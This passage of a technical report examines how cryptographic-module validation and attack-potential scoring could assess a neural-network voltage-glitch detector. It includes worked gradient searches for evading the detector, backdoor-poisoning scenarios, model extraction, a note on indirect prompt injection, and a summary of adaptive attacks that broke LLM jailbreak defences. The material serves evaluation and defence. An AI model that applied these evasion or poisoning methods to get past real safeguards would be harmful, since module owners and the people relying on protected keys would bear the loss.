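| Category | The vendor's claim | The laboratory's main check |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental failure protection | The module responds when voltage or temperature leaves the normal range | Move the voltage and temperature out of range and observe the response |
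| Protection from fault induction | The module meets Level 4 for physical security | Examine the documented techniques and the measures of their effect |
| Mitigation of other attacks | The module resists a named attack beyond the standard's requirements | Examine the documentation of the attack and the countermeasure |
| Excluded component or no security claimed | Nobody relies on the network for security | Confirm that it can't interfere with the approved functions |

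Environmental failure protection seems the obvious category for a voltage detector. In the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, on which the programme's manual is based, a Level 3 module must either have this protection or undergo environmental failure testing. A module with the protection monitors its temperature and voltage, and shuts down or erases its secrets when either leaves the normal range. A module without it can still pass if the laboratory shows that conditions outside the range don't compromise security. Level 4 requires the protection, an addition that Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* also notes.

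In that edition's voltage test, however, the tester gradually lowers the supply voltage from its normal range until the module shuts down or erases its secrets, then repeats the test while raising the voltage. Someone testing a module with built-in protection would presumably do much the same. A steady supply gives the network 64 equal readings, and with eight-bit readings only 256 of the $2^{512}$ possible windows are like that. The chip's own activity would add some variety, but the test wouldn't include the dips the network is meant to detect, which last less than a millionth of a second.

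The network might even fail this test when a simple rule would pass. The vendor's engineers trained it on sudden glitches. Even a very short glitch shows up in the readings, because the sensor holds the lowest and highest voltage since the previous reading and a glitch drives the two apart. If the supply sinks slowly to 1.0 volts, the two values may stay close together, and the window may show no sudden change. The written rule would erase the keys at 1.08 volts however slowly the voltage fell. A cautious vendor would keep the written limits for this requirement and use the network only for faster disturbances.

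These procedures may be changing. On November 20, 2026, NIST added guidance 7.4.A, "Environmental Testing". The log lists only the title, so it is unclear whether the guidance covers fast glitches.

The requirement for protection from fault induction most closely matches what the network does. The 2012 edition requires this protection only at Level 4, where the vendor must document the techniques and the metrics used to judge them. A vendor may claim Level 4 for physical security in a module that is Level 3 overall, but the module then also needs the complete protective envelope, which few vendors would add just to get credit for a glitch detector. Even at Level 4, a figure such as "99.9% of attempts detected" would probably count as a metric, although the vendor would have chosen the attempts.

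For a module at Level 3 in every area, the most likely category is therefore "mitigation of other attacks", which covers attacks for which the standard has no testable requirements. At Levels 1 to 3, the 2012 edition requires the documentation to list the attacks that the module is designed to mitigate. It postpones validation of the countermeasures until requirements and tests for them exist. At Level 4, the vendor must also document how the countermeasure works and how to test its effectiveness. NIST added guidance 12.A to these rules in May 2021, and its log shows no later change to it. The vendor could plausibly list the voltage network in the security policy as a countermeasure to fault injection based on documentation alone, without a measured miss rate.

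This category isn't a perfect fit because the standard addresses fault injection at Level 4, so a strict reviewer might object to calling it an "other" attack at Level 3. The laboratory could settle this by sending the programme a formal request for guidance, using the procedure in NIST's manual. The answer could become new Implementation Guidance for every laboratory.

Lastly, the vendor might try to claim no security for the network. The phrase "no security claimed" comes from guidance 2.4.A, which lets a module use a cryptographic algorithm if nobody relies on it for security. NIST's log mentions MD5, an old hash function, and a simple XOR operation in connection with the guidance's examples. The guidance doesn't fit a fault detector well, because a fault detector isn't a cryptographic algorithm.

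A vendor can also exclude a component from the requirements (guidance 2.3.D), but only if the component does not interfere with the module's approved operation. The model that predicts when the cooling fan will wear out could qualify. A network that can erase every key in the module could hardly meet this condition. If the vendor disconnected it from the erasure circuit and let it write only to a log, exclusion would be more plausible, and the module would no longer be AI-enabled in the sense used here.

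### The programme in late 2026

NIST's website gives a round figure of over 1,000 active modules, which may predate September 21, 2026, when the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* says that federal agencies "should not include" modules with historical status in new procurements. Vendors that still sell the older modules to government therefore have a strong reason to get new certificates, and a reason to leave out anything that might delay the review, such as an unusual learned component.

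The programme doesn't appear to have adopted the 2025 editions of the ISO standards. NIST's list of governing documents still shows the 2015 and 2017 versions. That list is weak evidence, because it also describes the management manual as a first draft from 2020, and NIST has issued several versions since. The guidance log is better evidence. It lists dozens of changes up to November 20, 2026, some as small as a corrected reference, but no move to the new editions.

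Adopting them might not help with learned components anyway. The table of contents in ISO/IEC's 2025 test standard has no heading for trained models. It lists environmental failure protection and mitigation of other attacks as separate subjects, with a further requirement for the latter at Level 4.

NIST is also trying to make validation faster through an automation project, which has produced a standard data format for test evidence and a way to filter out requirements that don't apply to a given module. According to NIST, physical security tests are outside the project's scope, partly because of the nature of tests such as checking whether someone can remove a tamper-resistant sticker without leaving a trace. An attempt to fool the voltage network would also be hard to automate, since it depends on a person's skill and needs the actual chip. If automation makes routine tests much cheaper,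 such attempts could look expensive by comparison, but it could also free laboratory staff to do them.

Three sessions at the April 2026 conference were about the automation project, and none had a title about validating a learned component inside a module. The closest was probably a talk on tools for assessing how well AI hardware resists glitches and leaks, though its title suggests it was about protecting AI chips from attack rather than using AI to protect keys.

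However, the programme is tightening its tests for one kind of component with statistical behaviour, the physical noise source a module uses to make its keys. NIST strongly recommends that laboratories evaluate these sources under multiple operating conditions, and will require this after December 31, 2026. A similar rule would make sense for a voltage network trained on chips at room temperature.

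Changes like this can be hard for vendors to follow. Geomys, which maintains the Go module, reported in February 2026 that its laboratory had apparently not asked for data that a new test procedure for noise sources might require. As far as Geomys could tell, the procedure wasn't publicly documented. A new test for learned components could cause the same problem if laboratories learned of it before vendors did.

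### Are the present rules enough?

A vendor could argue that none of this calls for new tests. The network is ordinary firmware, and its parameters are a table of numbers like many others in a module. The signature protects them, and a retrained network would go through revalidation like any other firmware change. The laboratory still tests every approved algorithm. The rules don't require a Level 3 module to detect fast glitches, so even if the network misses every one, the owner is no worse off than with a conventional module that has no glitch detector.

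I think this argument is right about some designs. If the module keeps its written voltage limits and the network can only add an entry to a log, a missed attack leaves the owner no worse off than with the conventional design, and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of somebody's time, so a laboratory has better uses for its budget than attacking that network.

The invented module is different because its network erases keys. To support a claim of at most one false erasure in ten years, a laboratory would have to run modules for a combined 30 years without an alarm. By the rule used earlier for clean recordings, the highest rate compatible with no alarms is about 3 divided by the amount of testing. The laboratory could run 360 modules for a month, but the result would cover only laboratory conditions. Testing one module for a week without an alarm would be compatible with a false erasure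 every two or three days. None of the validation steps described above includes a test of the false erasure rate.

The network also replaced the written limits in the original design. Such a module could be less safe than a conventional one, because the network might not respond to a slow fall in voltage. The environmental test might detect this, but only if the vendor relied on the network for environmental failure protection and the laboratory tested it in that role.

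Buyers may also misread the certificate. Suppose the security policy lists fault injection among the attacks the module mitigates. A buyer who knows that an accredited laboratory tested the module may well conclude that the laboratory tested this claim in the same way as the encryption. The buyer might then put the module in a less secure room or choose it over a competing module with better shielding.

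Part of this gap has nothing to do with AI, because the same goes for any glitch detector. HEED's written rule, for example, would fall under the same categories and might get the same document check. But a tester who reads HEED's rule knows to try disturbances that change the sensor's count by two or less in each clock cycle. The voltage network's 1,057 parameters don't suggest any particular test, so a laboratory that reads only the design documents will learn less about the network than about HEED's rule.

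The argument fails completely for a learned component that grants access. If a fingerprint matcher inside a security key accepts a rubber copy, the module will sign whatever the thief submits. The signature will be correct, the firmware will be unchanged and every self-test will pass.

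## Who would attack the learned component, and how hard must the attack be?

The people who might attack a learned component include a thief with a rubber fingerprint, an employee of a company that supplies training data, a customer's administrator, and a stranger who sends the module requests over a network. Their opportunities differ greatly, so a laboratory has to decide which attackers to imitate before it plans a test. It also needs a measure of effort, because almost any device fails against someone with unlimited time and money.

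### Attacks and the access they need

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, classifies the known attacks on AI systems. It treats predictive models, which classify or estimate things, separately from generative models, which produce text or images. Attacks on predictive models are divided into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model itself, so they include model extraction. Generative models can also be attacked through their input text.

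| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who has it in a cryptographic module |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control of the component's inputs | For a voltage sensor, anyone who can reach the power supply |
| Poisoning, including backdoors | Control of training data, training code or parameters | Suppliers and the vendor's developers |
| Privacy attacks, including model extraction | The ability to submit inputs and observe the results | Anyone with a module of the same type |
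| Prompting attacks on generative models | Control of text that the model reads | Remote callers, if the model reads anything they write |

A supplier might provide recordings of glitches, ready-trained parameters or the training software, and a dishonest employee there could use any of these to poison the voltage network. The vendor's own developers can do the same and then get the result signed, so the integrity check does not protect against them. A backdoor also needs someone to present the trigger later. For example, a supplier's employee might add recordings in which a particular ripple comes just before a glitch, and label them as normal. A thief who knew about the ripple could then suppress the alarm by producing it just before each glitch.

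The operator (the customer's own staff) can reach the power cable but can't change the parameters without a vendor-signed update. If a component keeps learning from daily requests, however, anyone who can send requests has some control over its training data, and a remote caller becomes the main threat. Such a caller poses little threat to the voltage network, because requests affect only the small voltage dips that the chip's own activity causes.

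Privacy attacks matter more for a fingerprint matcher, whose training data may come from real people, than for the voltage network. The voltage network's training data are recordings of glitches on sample modules, and nobody is harmed if an attacker works out which recordings the vendor used. The main danger for the voltage network is model extraction, because an attacker with a good copy of the network can look for its mistakes on his own computer.

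Deliberately triggering a false alarm doesn't fit neatly into NIST's scheme, in which Vassilev and colleagues class evasion as a violation of integrity. Like evasion, it takes a crafted input, but the attacker aims to deny the owner use of the module. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the EU cybersecurity agency's guide to rating attacks on such chips, treats misusing a sensor and getting past it as separate attacks. A laboratory could likewise treat false alarms and evasion as separate attacks on the network.

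None of the components described so far is generative. If a vendor put a language model inside a module to screen the request log, a remote caller might hide instructions for the model in the name they give a key. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection.

### A thief who can practise

ENISA assumes that attackers can obtain samples of the product and study them for as long as they like, which is reasonable for a module on general sale. Every module of the same type with the same firmware has the same 1,057 parameters, so an attacker who buys one has a copy of the network he needs to fool, even if he can't read out the parameters.

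Practice helps him because one mistake on the stolen module erases the keys he is after. If he makes a mistake on his own module, he only has to load a new test key, assuming the module still works after an erasure. Practice also saves time after the theft. In one of ENISA's examples, the card issuer deactivates a card's keys within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week isn't practical. But a thief who has spent a month practising on another card may need only an afternoon with the stolen one.

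The thief would start with a black-box attack, made without knowledge of the model's internals. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its defences. The thief can't see the network's score, but he can see whether the module erased its keys. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 queries would take a little over eight hours.

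That is probably optimistic for a power supply. Researchers usually submit exact inputs to a model, but a glitch generator is noisy, and the thief's glitch must also disrupt the processor. Vassilev and colleagues report a similar problem in network security, where methods designed for images produce inputs that could never occur. They also describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Real attackers got past it by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. A thief might likewise just try many glitch shapes until one worked.

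Some modules are always kept in a locked room. Under the general evaluation method of the Common Criteria (2022), evaluators may treat a tampering weakness as unexploitable if only authorised people can reach the product. Applying this rule would exclude thieves from the analysis, but it would also remove most of the reason for having a glitch detector. If a vendor claims that the network protects the keys from someone with physical access, the laboratory should test the network against an attacker with that access.

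### How the Common Criteria score an attack

Attack potential is a sum of points, and a higher total means a harder attack. In the general method, time can contribute up to 19 points, while expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment can contribute at most 11 each (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*).

Whether a weakness causes the product to fail depends on the evaluation's target level. If the target is resistance to an attacker with Basic attack potential, the product fails when such an attacker could exploit the weakness. If only a stronger attacker could exploit it, evaluators record it as a "residual vulnerability", and the product can still be certified.

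ENISA's smart-card version scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. Finding includes working out the attack and demonstrating it, and results in a script that a different person then follows on another copy of the product. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), the guide's web page, lists version 2, dated 16 December 2025, as the applicable one. That version's points are as follows, with finding before the slash and repeating after it.

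| Factor | Points for finding / repeating |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
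| Access to samples | Under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (finding only) |

If $p_i$ is the number of points for finding under factor $i$, and $q_i$ the number for repeating, the score is

$$S = \sum_i (p_i + q_i)$$

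The evaluators rate the product by its easiest successful attack. If that attack scores 15 or less, the product gets no rating. A score of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers with Basic potential, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High.

Thiebeauld (2015) gives a worked example in which an attacker extracts an AES key from a secure chip by statistical analysis of its emissions. Finding the attack takes an expert less than a month with specialised equipment and critical knowledge of the design (17 points). Repeating it takes a proficient person less than a day with specialised equipment (9 points). The total of 26 is a Moderate rating, but six of those points are for the secrecy of the design. If the attack needed only public information, the score would be 20 and the rating would fall two steps to Basic.

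### The sum for the voltage network

Suppose a thief wants a private RSA key from the invented module. He has to find a glitch that makes the module produce a faulty signature while the network's score stays below the threshold. The sum depends on several assumptions:

- A glitch at the power connector reaches the chip, so he doesn't have to open the case.
- He has only public documents and a few modules that he bought.
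- Automated trials take ten seconds each, and he finds a suitable glitch within two weeks, or about 120,000 trials.
- The glitch works reliably enough that he needs fewer than ten stolen modules.

ENISA lists an electrical glitching workstation as standard equipment. The thief counts as an expert while he is searching, because he has to adapt a known attack to a new countermeasure. Someone who follows his script only needs to be proficient.

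| Factor | Finding | Points | Repeating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month | 3 | Under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Access | Under 10 modules | 0 | Under 10 modules | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 1 | Standard | 2 |
| Special test samples | Not needed | 0 | – | – |
| **Total** | | **9** | | **7** |

The score is 16, the lowest that earns a Basic rating. If repeating the attack took under an hour instead of under a day, the score would be 13, and the module would get no rating.

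If the module had no glitch detector, a proficient person might find a working glitch within a week by following published instructions, and repeating it would take the same effort as before. That attack scores 12, so on these assumptions the network adds four points.

Keeping the parameters secret would raise the score only if the search without them failed. The thief doesn't need them, so the vendor can't claim the six points for critical knowledge, even if the parameters are closely guarded. An attacker who had them might need only a week to find the glitch, but his attack would score 21, and the easier attack determines the rating.

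The laboratory has less time than the thief, since ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for an entire new chip. Evaluators can therefore ask for special test samples, such as a module whose firmware reports the network's score and never erases the keys. They rate the attack both with and without the special sample and normally take the lower result. If the vendor guards these samples as critical, the attack scores about 24 with one and 16 without, so the rating is still based on the 16. The special sample would help the laboratory find the glitch without making the attack look easier than it is.

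Setting off the alarm deliberately would take far less effort. A layman with standard equipment could probably do it within an hour, the first time and every time after, which scores 3. Whether the module should fail for this depends on whether the vendor claims that it will stay available.

The smart-card table isn't ideal for a hardware security module because it gives zero points for access whether the thief needs one smart card or nine modules from locked data centres. JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, a related guide from the European certification bodies' joint library, keeps the split between finding an attack and repeating it but also takes the window of opportunity into account. It would probably give a well-guarded module a higher score.

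O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at the industry body GlobalPlatform, argues more broadly that evaluators apply the smart-card method to products it was never meant for, and that the method doesn't really account for attacks with several parts. He cites an attack on the protected part of a phone's processor that exploited four weaknesses in turn. Finding each weakness scored only 6 to 8 points. Under ENISA's rules, evaluators score the whole path once and use the highest level of expertise it requires, so combining four weaknesses adds little to the score beyond the extra time. The score might similarly understate the difficulty for a thief who had to defeat a cover switch as well as the voltage network.

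### ISO/IEC 25959

The smart-card points come from long experience with chips. The corresponding table for neural networks, ISO/IEC 25959, is still a draft. *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, the page on the proposal from the British standards body BSI, describes a practical problem for evaluators, who are supposed to search public sources for known attacks. About 2,750 papers published from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. An attack potential table would let evaluators set aside attacks that need more effort than the target level requires.

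The general table is hard to apply to deep learning because it has no terms specific to the field. The proposal would refine the table's factors with details from research papers, such as whether the attacker knows the model's internals, how much GPU time the attack needs, and how many queries it takes. It would also explain how the four Common Criteria levels relate to the three assurance levels in EU law.

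The proposal gives an example for each of three levels of risk. For image recognition in non-critical personal use, evaluators would focus on black-box attacks that need little skill. For an automated checkout, they would test physical attacks, such as a sticker that makes an expensive item look like a cheap one. For autonomous driving, they would assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model and its defences.

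The standard covers image recognition, although the proposal allows its use in other fields. Counting queries and preferring attacks that work in the physical world would both make sense for the voltage network. But another planned detail, the imperceptibility of an attack, is irrelevant to a power supply, so a laboratory that gave extra points for it would overstate the difficulty of glitching.

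Work on ISO/IEC 25959 began on 18 September 2025, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards body (*Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*). At its meeting that month, the responsible working group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, asked for a first working draft by 21 November (*WG 3 Recommendation Kunming September 2025 V10*, 2025). The group's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026) calls for more attack scenarios by 15 May 2026, an updated draft by 12 June and comments by 31 July. It also calls for a first draft of ISO/IEC 26160, a companion project on evaluating AI functions, and gives target publication dates for several other projects but not for 25959. ISO's project page lists 25959 at stage 20.60, when the committee circulates comments on a working draft.

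Naruki Kai of Japan leads the editors, and the March record lists six co-editors, from Japan, the United States, South Korea and China. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract of a talk given on 1 October 2026 at the International Common Criteria Conference, mentions eight editors in all and support from eight national standards bodies. The editors were still developing attack scenarios and were considering a later project to try the scores on a model product. Until someone does that, nobody will know whether two laboratories would give the same attack the same score.

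### Why a score can fall after the test

An attack potential score reflects how hard an attack is at the time of the evaluation, but the attack may become easier while the module is in use. One reason is that attacks often transfer between models. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker can train a substitute model, craft inputs that fool it, and use them against the real target. Some small changes to images fool networks with quite different designs. If the same held for voltage windows, a vendor who retrained the network after someone published a glitch might find that the old glitch still worked. Most of the evidence comes from images, though, so the laboratory would have to test whether glitches also transfer.

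A vendor's other products can also help an attacker. For example, the vendor might sell a cheap development board that runs the same network and displays its score. ENISA calls such a board a sibling product. If the board is on public sale but people don't generally know that it can replace the special test sample, the points for that sample drop from nine to two.

Reuse is a bigger problem for the voltage network because all the modules share it. Once someone publishes the glitch and the instructions, a second attacker can skip the search. Only the seven points for repeating the attack then apply to him, although the official score is still 16. O'Donoghue observes that losing the key of a single connected device is often tolerable, but an attack that scales to many devices is catastrophic. A buyer with thousands of modules should therefore check the points for repeating the attack as well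 as the total.

The vendor could make reuse harder by calibrating each module's alarm individually. Suppose a glitch from the thief's own module then worked on only one stolen module in 50. He would need about 50 stolen modules, which adds four points and brings the score to 20. For a rare product, the effect would be much larger. If $n$ is the number of units the vendor expects to build, ENISA treats an attack as not practical to repeat once it needs this many samples, or 500 if that is lower:

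$$\frac{n}{1 + (\log_{10} n)^3}$$

For a production run of 500 modules, the limit is 24. An attack that needs 50 modules counts as not practical, and the module gets a High rating for that attack. The calibration would have to prevent reuse in practice, and the laboratory would need several modules to check that it does.

Machine learning also makes attacks easier. In one kind of side-channel attack, the attacker takes a copy of the product on which he knows or can choose the key, and records its power consumption during many encryptions. He trains a neural network to infer secret intermediate values from these recordings, then applies the network to recordings from the target. ENISA has rules for rating such attacks, including the case where the attacker trains on a sibling product. It lists a high-end graphics card as standard equipment, so the computing power for training adds very little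 to the attack's score.

A similar approach might work against the voltage network. The thief could measure each glitch with an oscilloscope, note whether the alarm went off, and train a substitute network on the results. At ten seconds a trial, 10,000 trials would take about 28 hours. He could then search the substitute for promising glitches and try only those on a real module. For low-risk products, the ISO/IEC 25959 proposal would exclude attacks in which the attacker trains a model to generate the adversarial inputs. That seems too lenient if the training needs only an ordinary computer and freely available software.

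AI agents that plan and run much of an attack by themselves could also reduce the skill required. O'Donoghue lists them as a new topic for rating the time it takes to find a software vulnerability. Suppose an agent let a proficient person find the glitch in under a week, instead of an expert in under a month. The score would fall by three points for expertise and one for time, from 16 to 12. That matches the score of the module with no glitch detector, even though the network has not changed.

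An agent can't speed up the glitching equipment, though, so 120,000 trials would still take two weeks. It can shorten the attack only by needing fewer trials. A laboratory can use the same tools to find weaknesses within its three person-months, but it tests once, while attackers can return with better tools for as long as the module is in service.

ENISA's rules allow for some of this decline. The time spent developing a new type of attack counts towards the score only until a date that the certification body sets. ENISA also expects to revise its equipment categories as tools become cheaper. Neither rule automatically changes the score on an existing certificate.

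Scores would be easier to update if evaluators published the separate factors. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring the risk to machine-learning models, describes the attacker's effort with four values, which the user must interpret individually. Its developers tried it out in a case study on autonomous vehicles. The Common Criteria method adds its factors together, but a buyer who could see that five of the network's 16 points came from the need for an expert would know to check that assumption again in a few years.

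## How can a laboratory test for inputs crafted to fool the component?

To find out how easily an attacker could fool the voltage network, a laboratory has to search for the network's mistakes as an attacker would, or prove that it makes none within stated limits. Testing it on more recordings of ordinary glitches isn't enough. For either method, someone first has to specify exactly which inputs an attacker can produce, and for a power supply that may be the hardest part of the test.

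### Searching for a mistake

In the textbook version of the problem, the tester starts with an input $x$ that the model correctly classifies as $y$, and looks for a permitted change $\delta$ that makes the decision wrong:

$$\text{find } \delta \in \Delta(x) \text{ such that } f(x+\delta) \neq y$$

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right and for which no such change exists. A search gives only an upper bound on it. If a tester starts from 1,000 recorded glitches and finds a successful change for 300 of them, robust accuracy on those recordings is at most 70%. A better search might lower that bound to 10%.

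Random changes work badly when there are 64 numbers to adjust. A tester who has the parameters can use the gradient instead, which gives the effect of a small change in each reading. The convenient quantity to track is $z = v \cdot h + c$, which the network computes just before squeezing the result into a score between 0 and 1. Its gradient is

$$\nabla z = W^{\top}(v \odot a)$$

where $a$ has a 1 for each of the 16 entries of $h$ that is above zero and a 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, then works like this:

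1. Start from a recorded glitch that the network flags.
2. Compute the gradient at that window.
3. Move every reading a small step in the direction that lowers $z$.
4. If the new window is outside the permitted set, replace it with the nearest window inside.
5. Repeat until the alarm stays silent or the budget runs out, then start again from another recording, because a single search can get stuck.

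With a threshold of 0.9, the alarm goes off when $z$ exceeds $\ln 9$, or about 2.20. Suppose a recorded glitch scores 0.97, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 3.48. The search then has to lower $z$ by 1.28. If changing a reading by one step of the eight-bit sensor shifts $z$ by 0.01 on average, changing all 64 readings by two steps each is enough, provided the same entries of $h$ stay above zero. The search uses the gradient to choose the direction of each change so that they all lower $z$, which random noise would almost never do.

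### The waveforms a thief can produce

This search sets each reading independently, whereas a real attacker sets the controls of a glitch generator, and the readings result from those settings. The search may therefore find windows that can't occur, such as one in which the lowest voltage in a millisecond is above the highest.

The laboratory should therefore search over generator settings. Let $u$ be the depth, length, timing and other settings of a glitch, $U$ the set of settings available to the thief, and $r_k(u)$ the $k$-th window that the sensor records after the glitch starts. The problem becomes

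$$\text{find } u \in U \text{ such that the signature is faulty and } z(r_k(u)) \le \ln\frac{t}{1-t} \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, K$$

The right-hand side is the threshold $t$ on the scale of $z$. $K$ matters because a glitch stays in view for 32 windows, moving along one place every millisecond, and the network can detect it in any of them. But the thief only has to get past the windows that the network scores before the faulty signature leaves the module. If that happens five milliseconds after the glitch, only about five windows count, because by the time a later alarm erases the key, the thief can already work it out.

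To justify $U$, the laboratory must consider the thief's equipment and the circuit board. The equipment limits how far and how fast he can change the voltage, and how precisely he can time the change. The board's capacitors smooth out a fast pulse before it reaches the chip, unless he removes them, as Gambra and colleagues did. A laboratory that leaves the capacitors in place is assuming that he can't open the case without triggering another alarm, and it should record that assumption.

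The sensor also limits which inputs a thief can produce. It holds the lowest and highest voltage since the last reading, so he can easily push the two values apart but would struggle to bring them closer together than the chip's own activity allows. A common rule in image recognition is that no number may change by more than some small $\varepsilon$. That rule would be wrong here because it would admit windows that are quieter than a working chip can be and exclude most deep glitches.

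The laboratory could take a special sample that outputs its readings and never erases its keys, run the generator through its settings, and record what the sensor registers. Nobody can compute a gradient through a physical chip, so the tester can instead fit a mathematical model of the path from generator to sensor, run the gradient search on the model and the network together, and replay the best candidates on the hardware. The tester can also search without gradients. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest between tools for checking neural networks. One entrant, SobolBox, uses a gradient-free search that spreads trial inputs evenly over the permitted ranges, then refines the most promising ones with general-purpose optimisation. The same procedure would work on generator settings,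 although each trial would take seconds instead of microseconds.

A vendor has an interest in keeping the permitted set $U$ small. One of the contest's benchmarks tests whether vision models keep recognising an object when the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. That is a reasonable challenge for software tools, but labelling a product "robust to camera movement" on that basis would mislead people. A laboratory could make such choices visible by widening the limits until the network fails and reporting that point alongside the pass or fail result, for example "first miss with pulses shorter than 40 nanoseconds".

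### Why fixed attack suites overstate robustness

A standards body might prefer to publish a list of, say, 500 glitches that every laboratory must try, because two laboratories would then get the same result, as ISO/IEC 24759 intends. But vendors would train their networks on the list, and a network can also withstand the listed attacks for reasons unrelated to robustness.

The voltage network could block the gradient search by accident if a tester runs the search on the final score $s$ instead of on $z$. The gradient of $s$ contains the factor $s(1-s)$. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, any $z$ above about 17 gives a score of exactly 1, so this factor is zero. The search then has no direction to move in and stops where it started, and the tester records that the attack failed on that glitch. If the tester switches to $z$, the same search may succeed at once. Researchers call this problem gradient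 masking or obfuscated gradients.

Such tests have misled many experts. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, recounts the main episodes. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described obfuscated gradients as a systematic failure and fully or partly broke seven defences from a single conference. In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks that need no tuning into a suite called AutoAttack and used it to re-evaluate more than 50 defended models. Robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. A later attack, designed for models in which one part of the gradient outweighs another, did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

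A suite like AutoAttack is still a useful minimum, since failing it shows that a network is not robust. Passing it, however, does not measure robustness. The alternative is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites several papers, including one by Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in which variants of known, simple attacks broke defences published at leading conferences.

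In the largest recent demonstration, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences meant to stop people from tricking language models into harmful answers or unauthorised actions. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. For each defence, the researchers used whichever of four approaches seemed most promising: gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, or human attackers, including more than 500 participants in an online contest. The automated attacks all repeatedly proposed candidate inputs, scored them against the defence and used the scores to choose the next candidates. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

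Four of the 12 were separate detectors trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks, so they are the most similar to the voltage network. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. In these tests, the attacker could see the detector's confidence score. A thief can't see the voltage network's score, but a laboratory with the special sample can, so it can run the same kind of search.

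Another defence relied partly on the attacker not knowing how it worked. The search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. On a selected subset of tests, the search found a successful attack in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively found one in every case.

These percentages don't carry over to a power supply. Language models accept almost any text, whereas the voltage network takes 64 numbers that physics constrains. Gradient methods are also unreliable on text but work very well on numerical inputs. Nasr and colleagues point out that simple automated attacks on image classifiers outperform people. They gave their attackers ample computing power to find out whether each defence worked at all. An attack potential score depends on how much effort the attack takes, so a laboratory would need to record the number of trials, the hours and the equipment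 as well as the outcome.

The method does carry over. An adaptive tester would read the voltage network's design and look for whatever it can't register, which would lead to attacks that wouldn't be on a list drawn up before anyone had seen the design. For instance, the sensor keeps only the extremes of each millisecond, so the thief could make five equally deep glitches within one millisecond and produce the same reading as a single glitch. He could also make the supply slightly noisy for 32 milliseconds beforehand, so that the network has no quiet background to compare the glitch with.

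The drawback is that the result depends on the tester's skill. A method for testing verification tools could also measure that skill. Ladner and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately planted mistakes that ordinary searches have trouble finding, so a tool that reports no mistakes must be wrong. A validation authority could test laboratories similarly by sending each one 20 voltage networks with known blind spots and counting how many it finds. "No attack found" would carry more weight from a laboratory that found 18 than from one that found six.

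### Proving that there is no mistake

A search that finds no adversarial inputs doesn't prove that a better search would also find none. Formal verification can prove this for small networks. A verifier takes the network, a set of inputs and a claim about the output, and either proves the claim for every input in the set, produces a counterexample, or runs out of time.

The simplest technique pushes ranges through the network. If a reading lies between two values, then so does every sum and product that depends on it, and the tool works out limits for $z$ step by step. These limits are always safe but often too wide. Take a toy network with one input $x$ between 0 and 2:

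$$z = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$$

The first term lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1, so the range method puts $z$ between −1 and 2. But $z$ never falls below 0, because both terms depend on the same $x$. The tool can fix this by splitting the problem at $x = 1$. Below that point $z = x$, and above it $z = 1$, so the true range is 0 to 1. Verifiers combine better versions of the range method with this kind of splitting, called branch and bound.

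Each of the voltage network's 16 hidden entries is either zero or positive, so there are at most $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ combinations. Within each combination, $z$ is a linear function of the readings, and a standard linear-programming routine can find its minimum. At a tenth of a second per combination, one question would take less than two hours, even without the shortcuts.

Professional tools handle far larger networks. The 2026 contest ranked 13 of them on networks with from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The benchmark most like the voltage network comes from Collins Aerospace and consists of three networks that read a time series from aircraft sensors and estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Each has at least 60,000 parameters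 and 400 inputs.

The Collins engineers wrote three kinds of claim for their networks, and each has a useful counterpart in the module:

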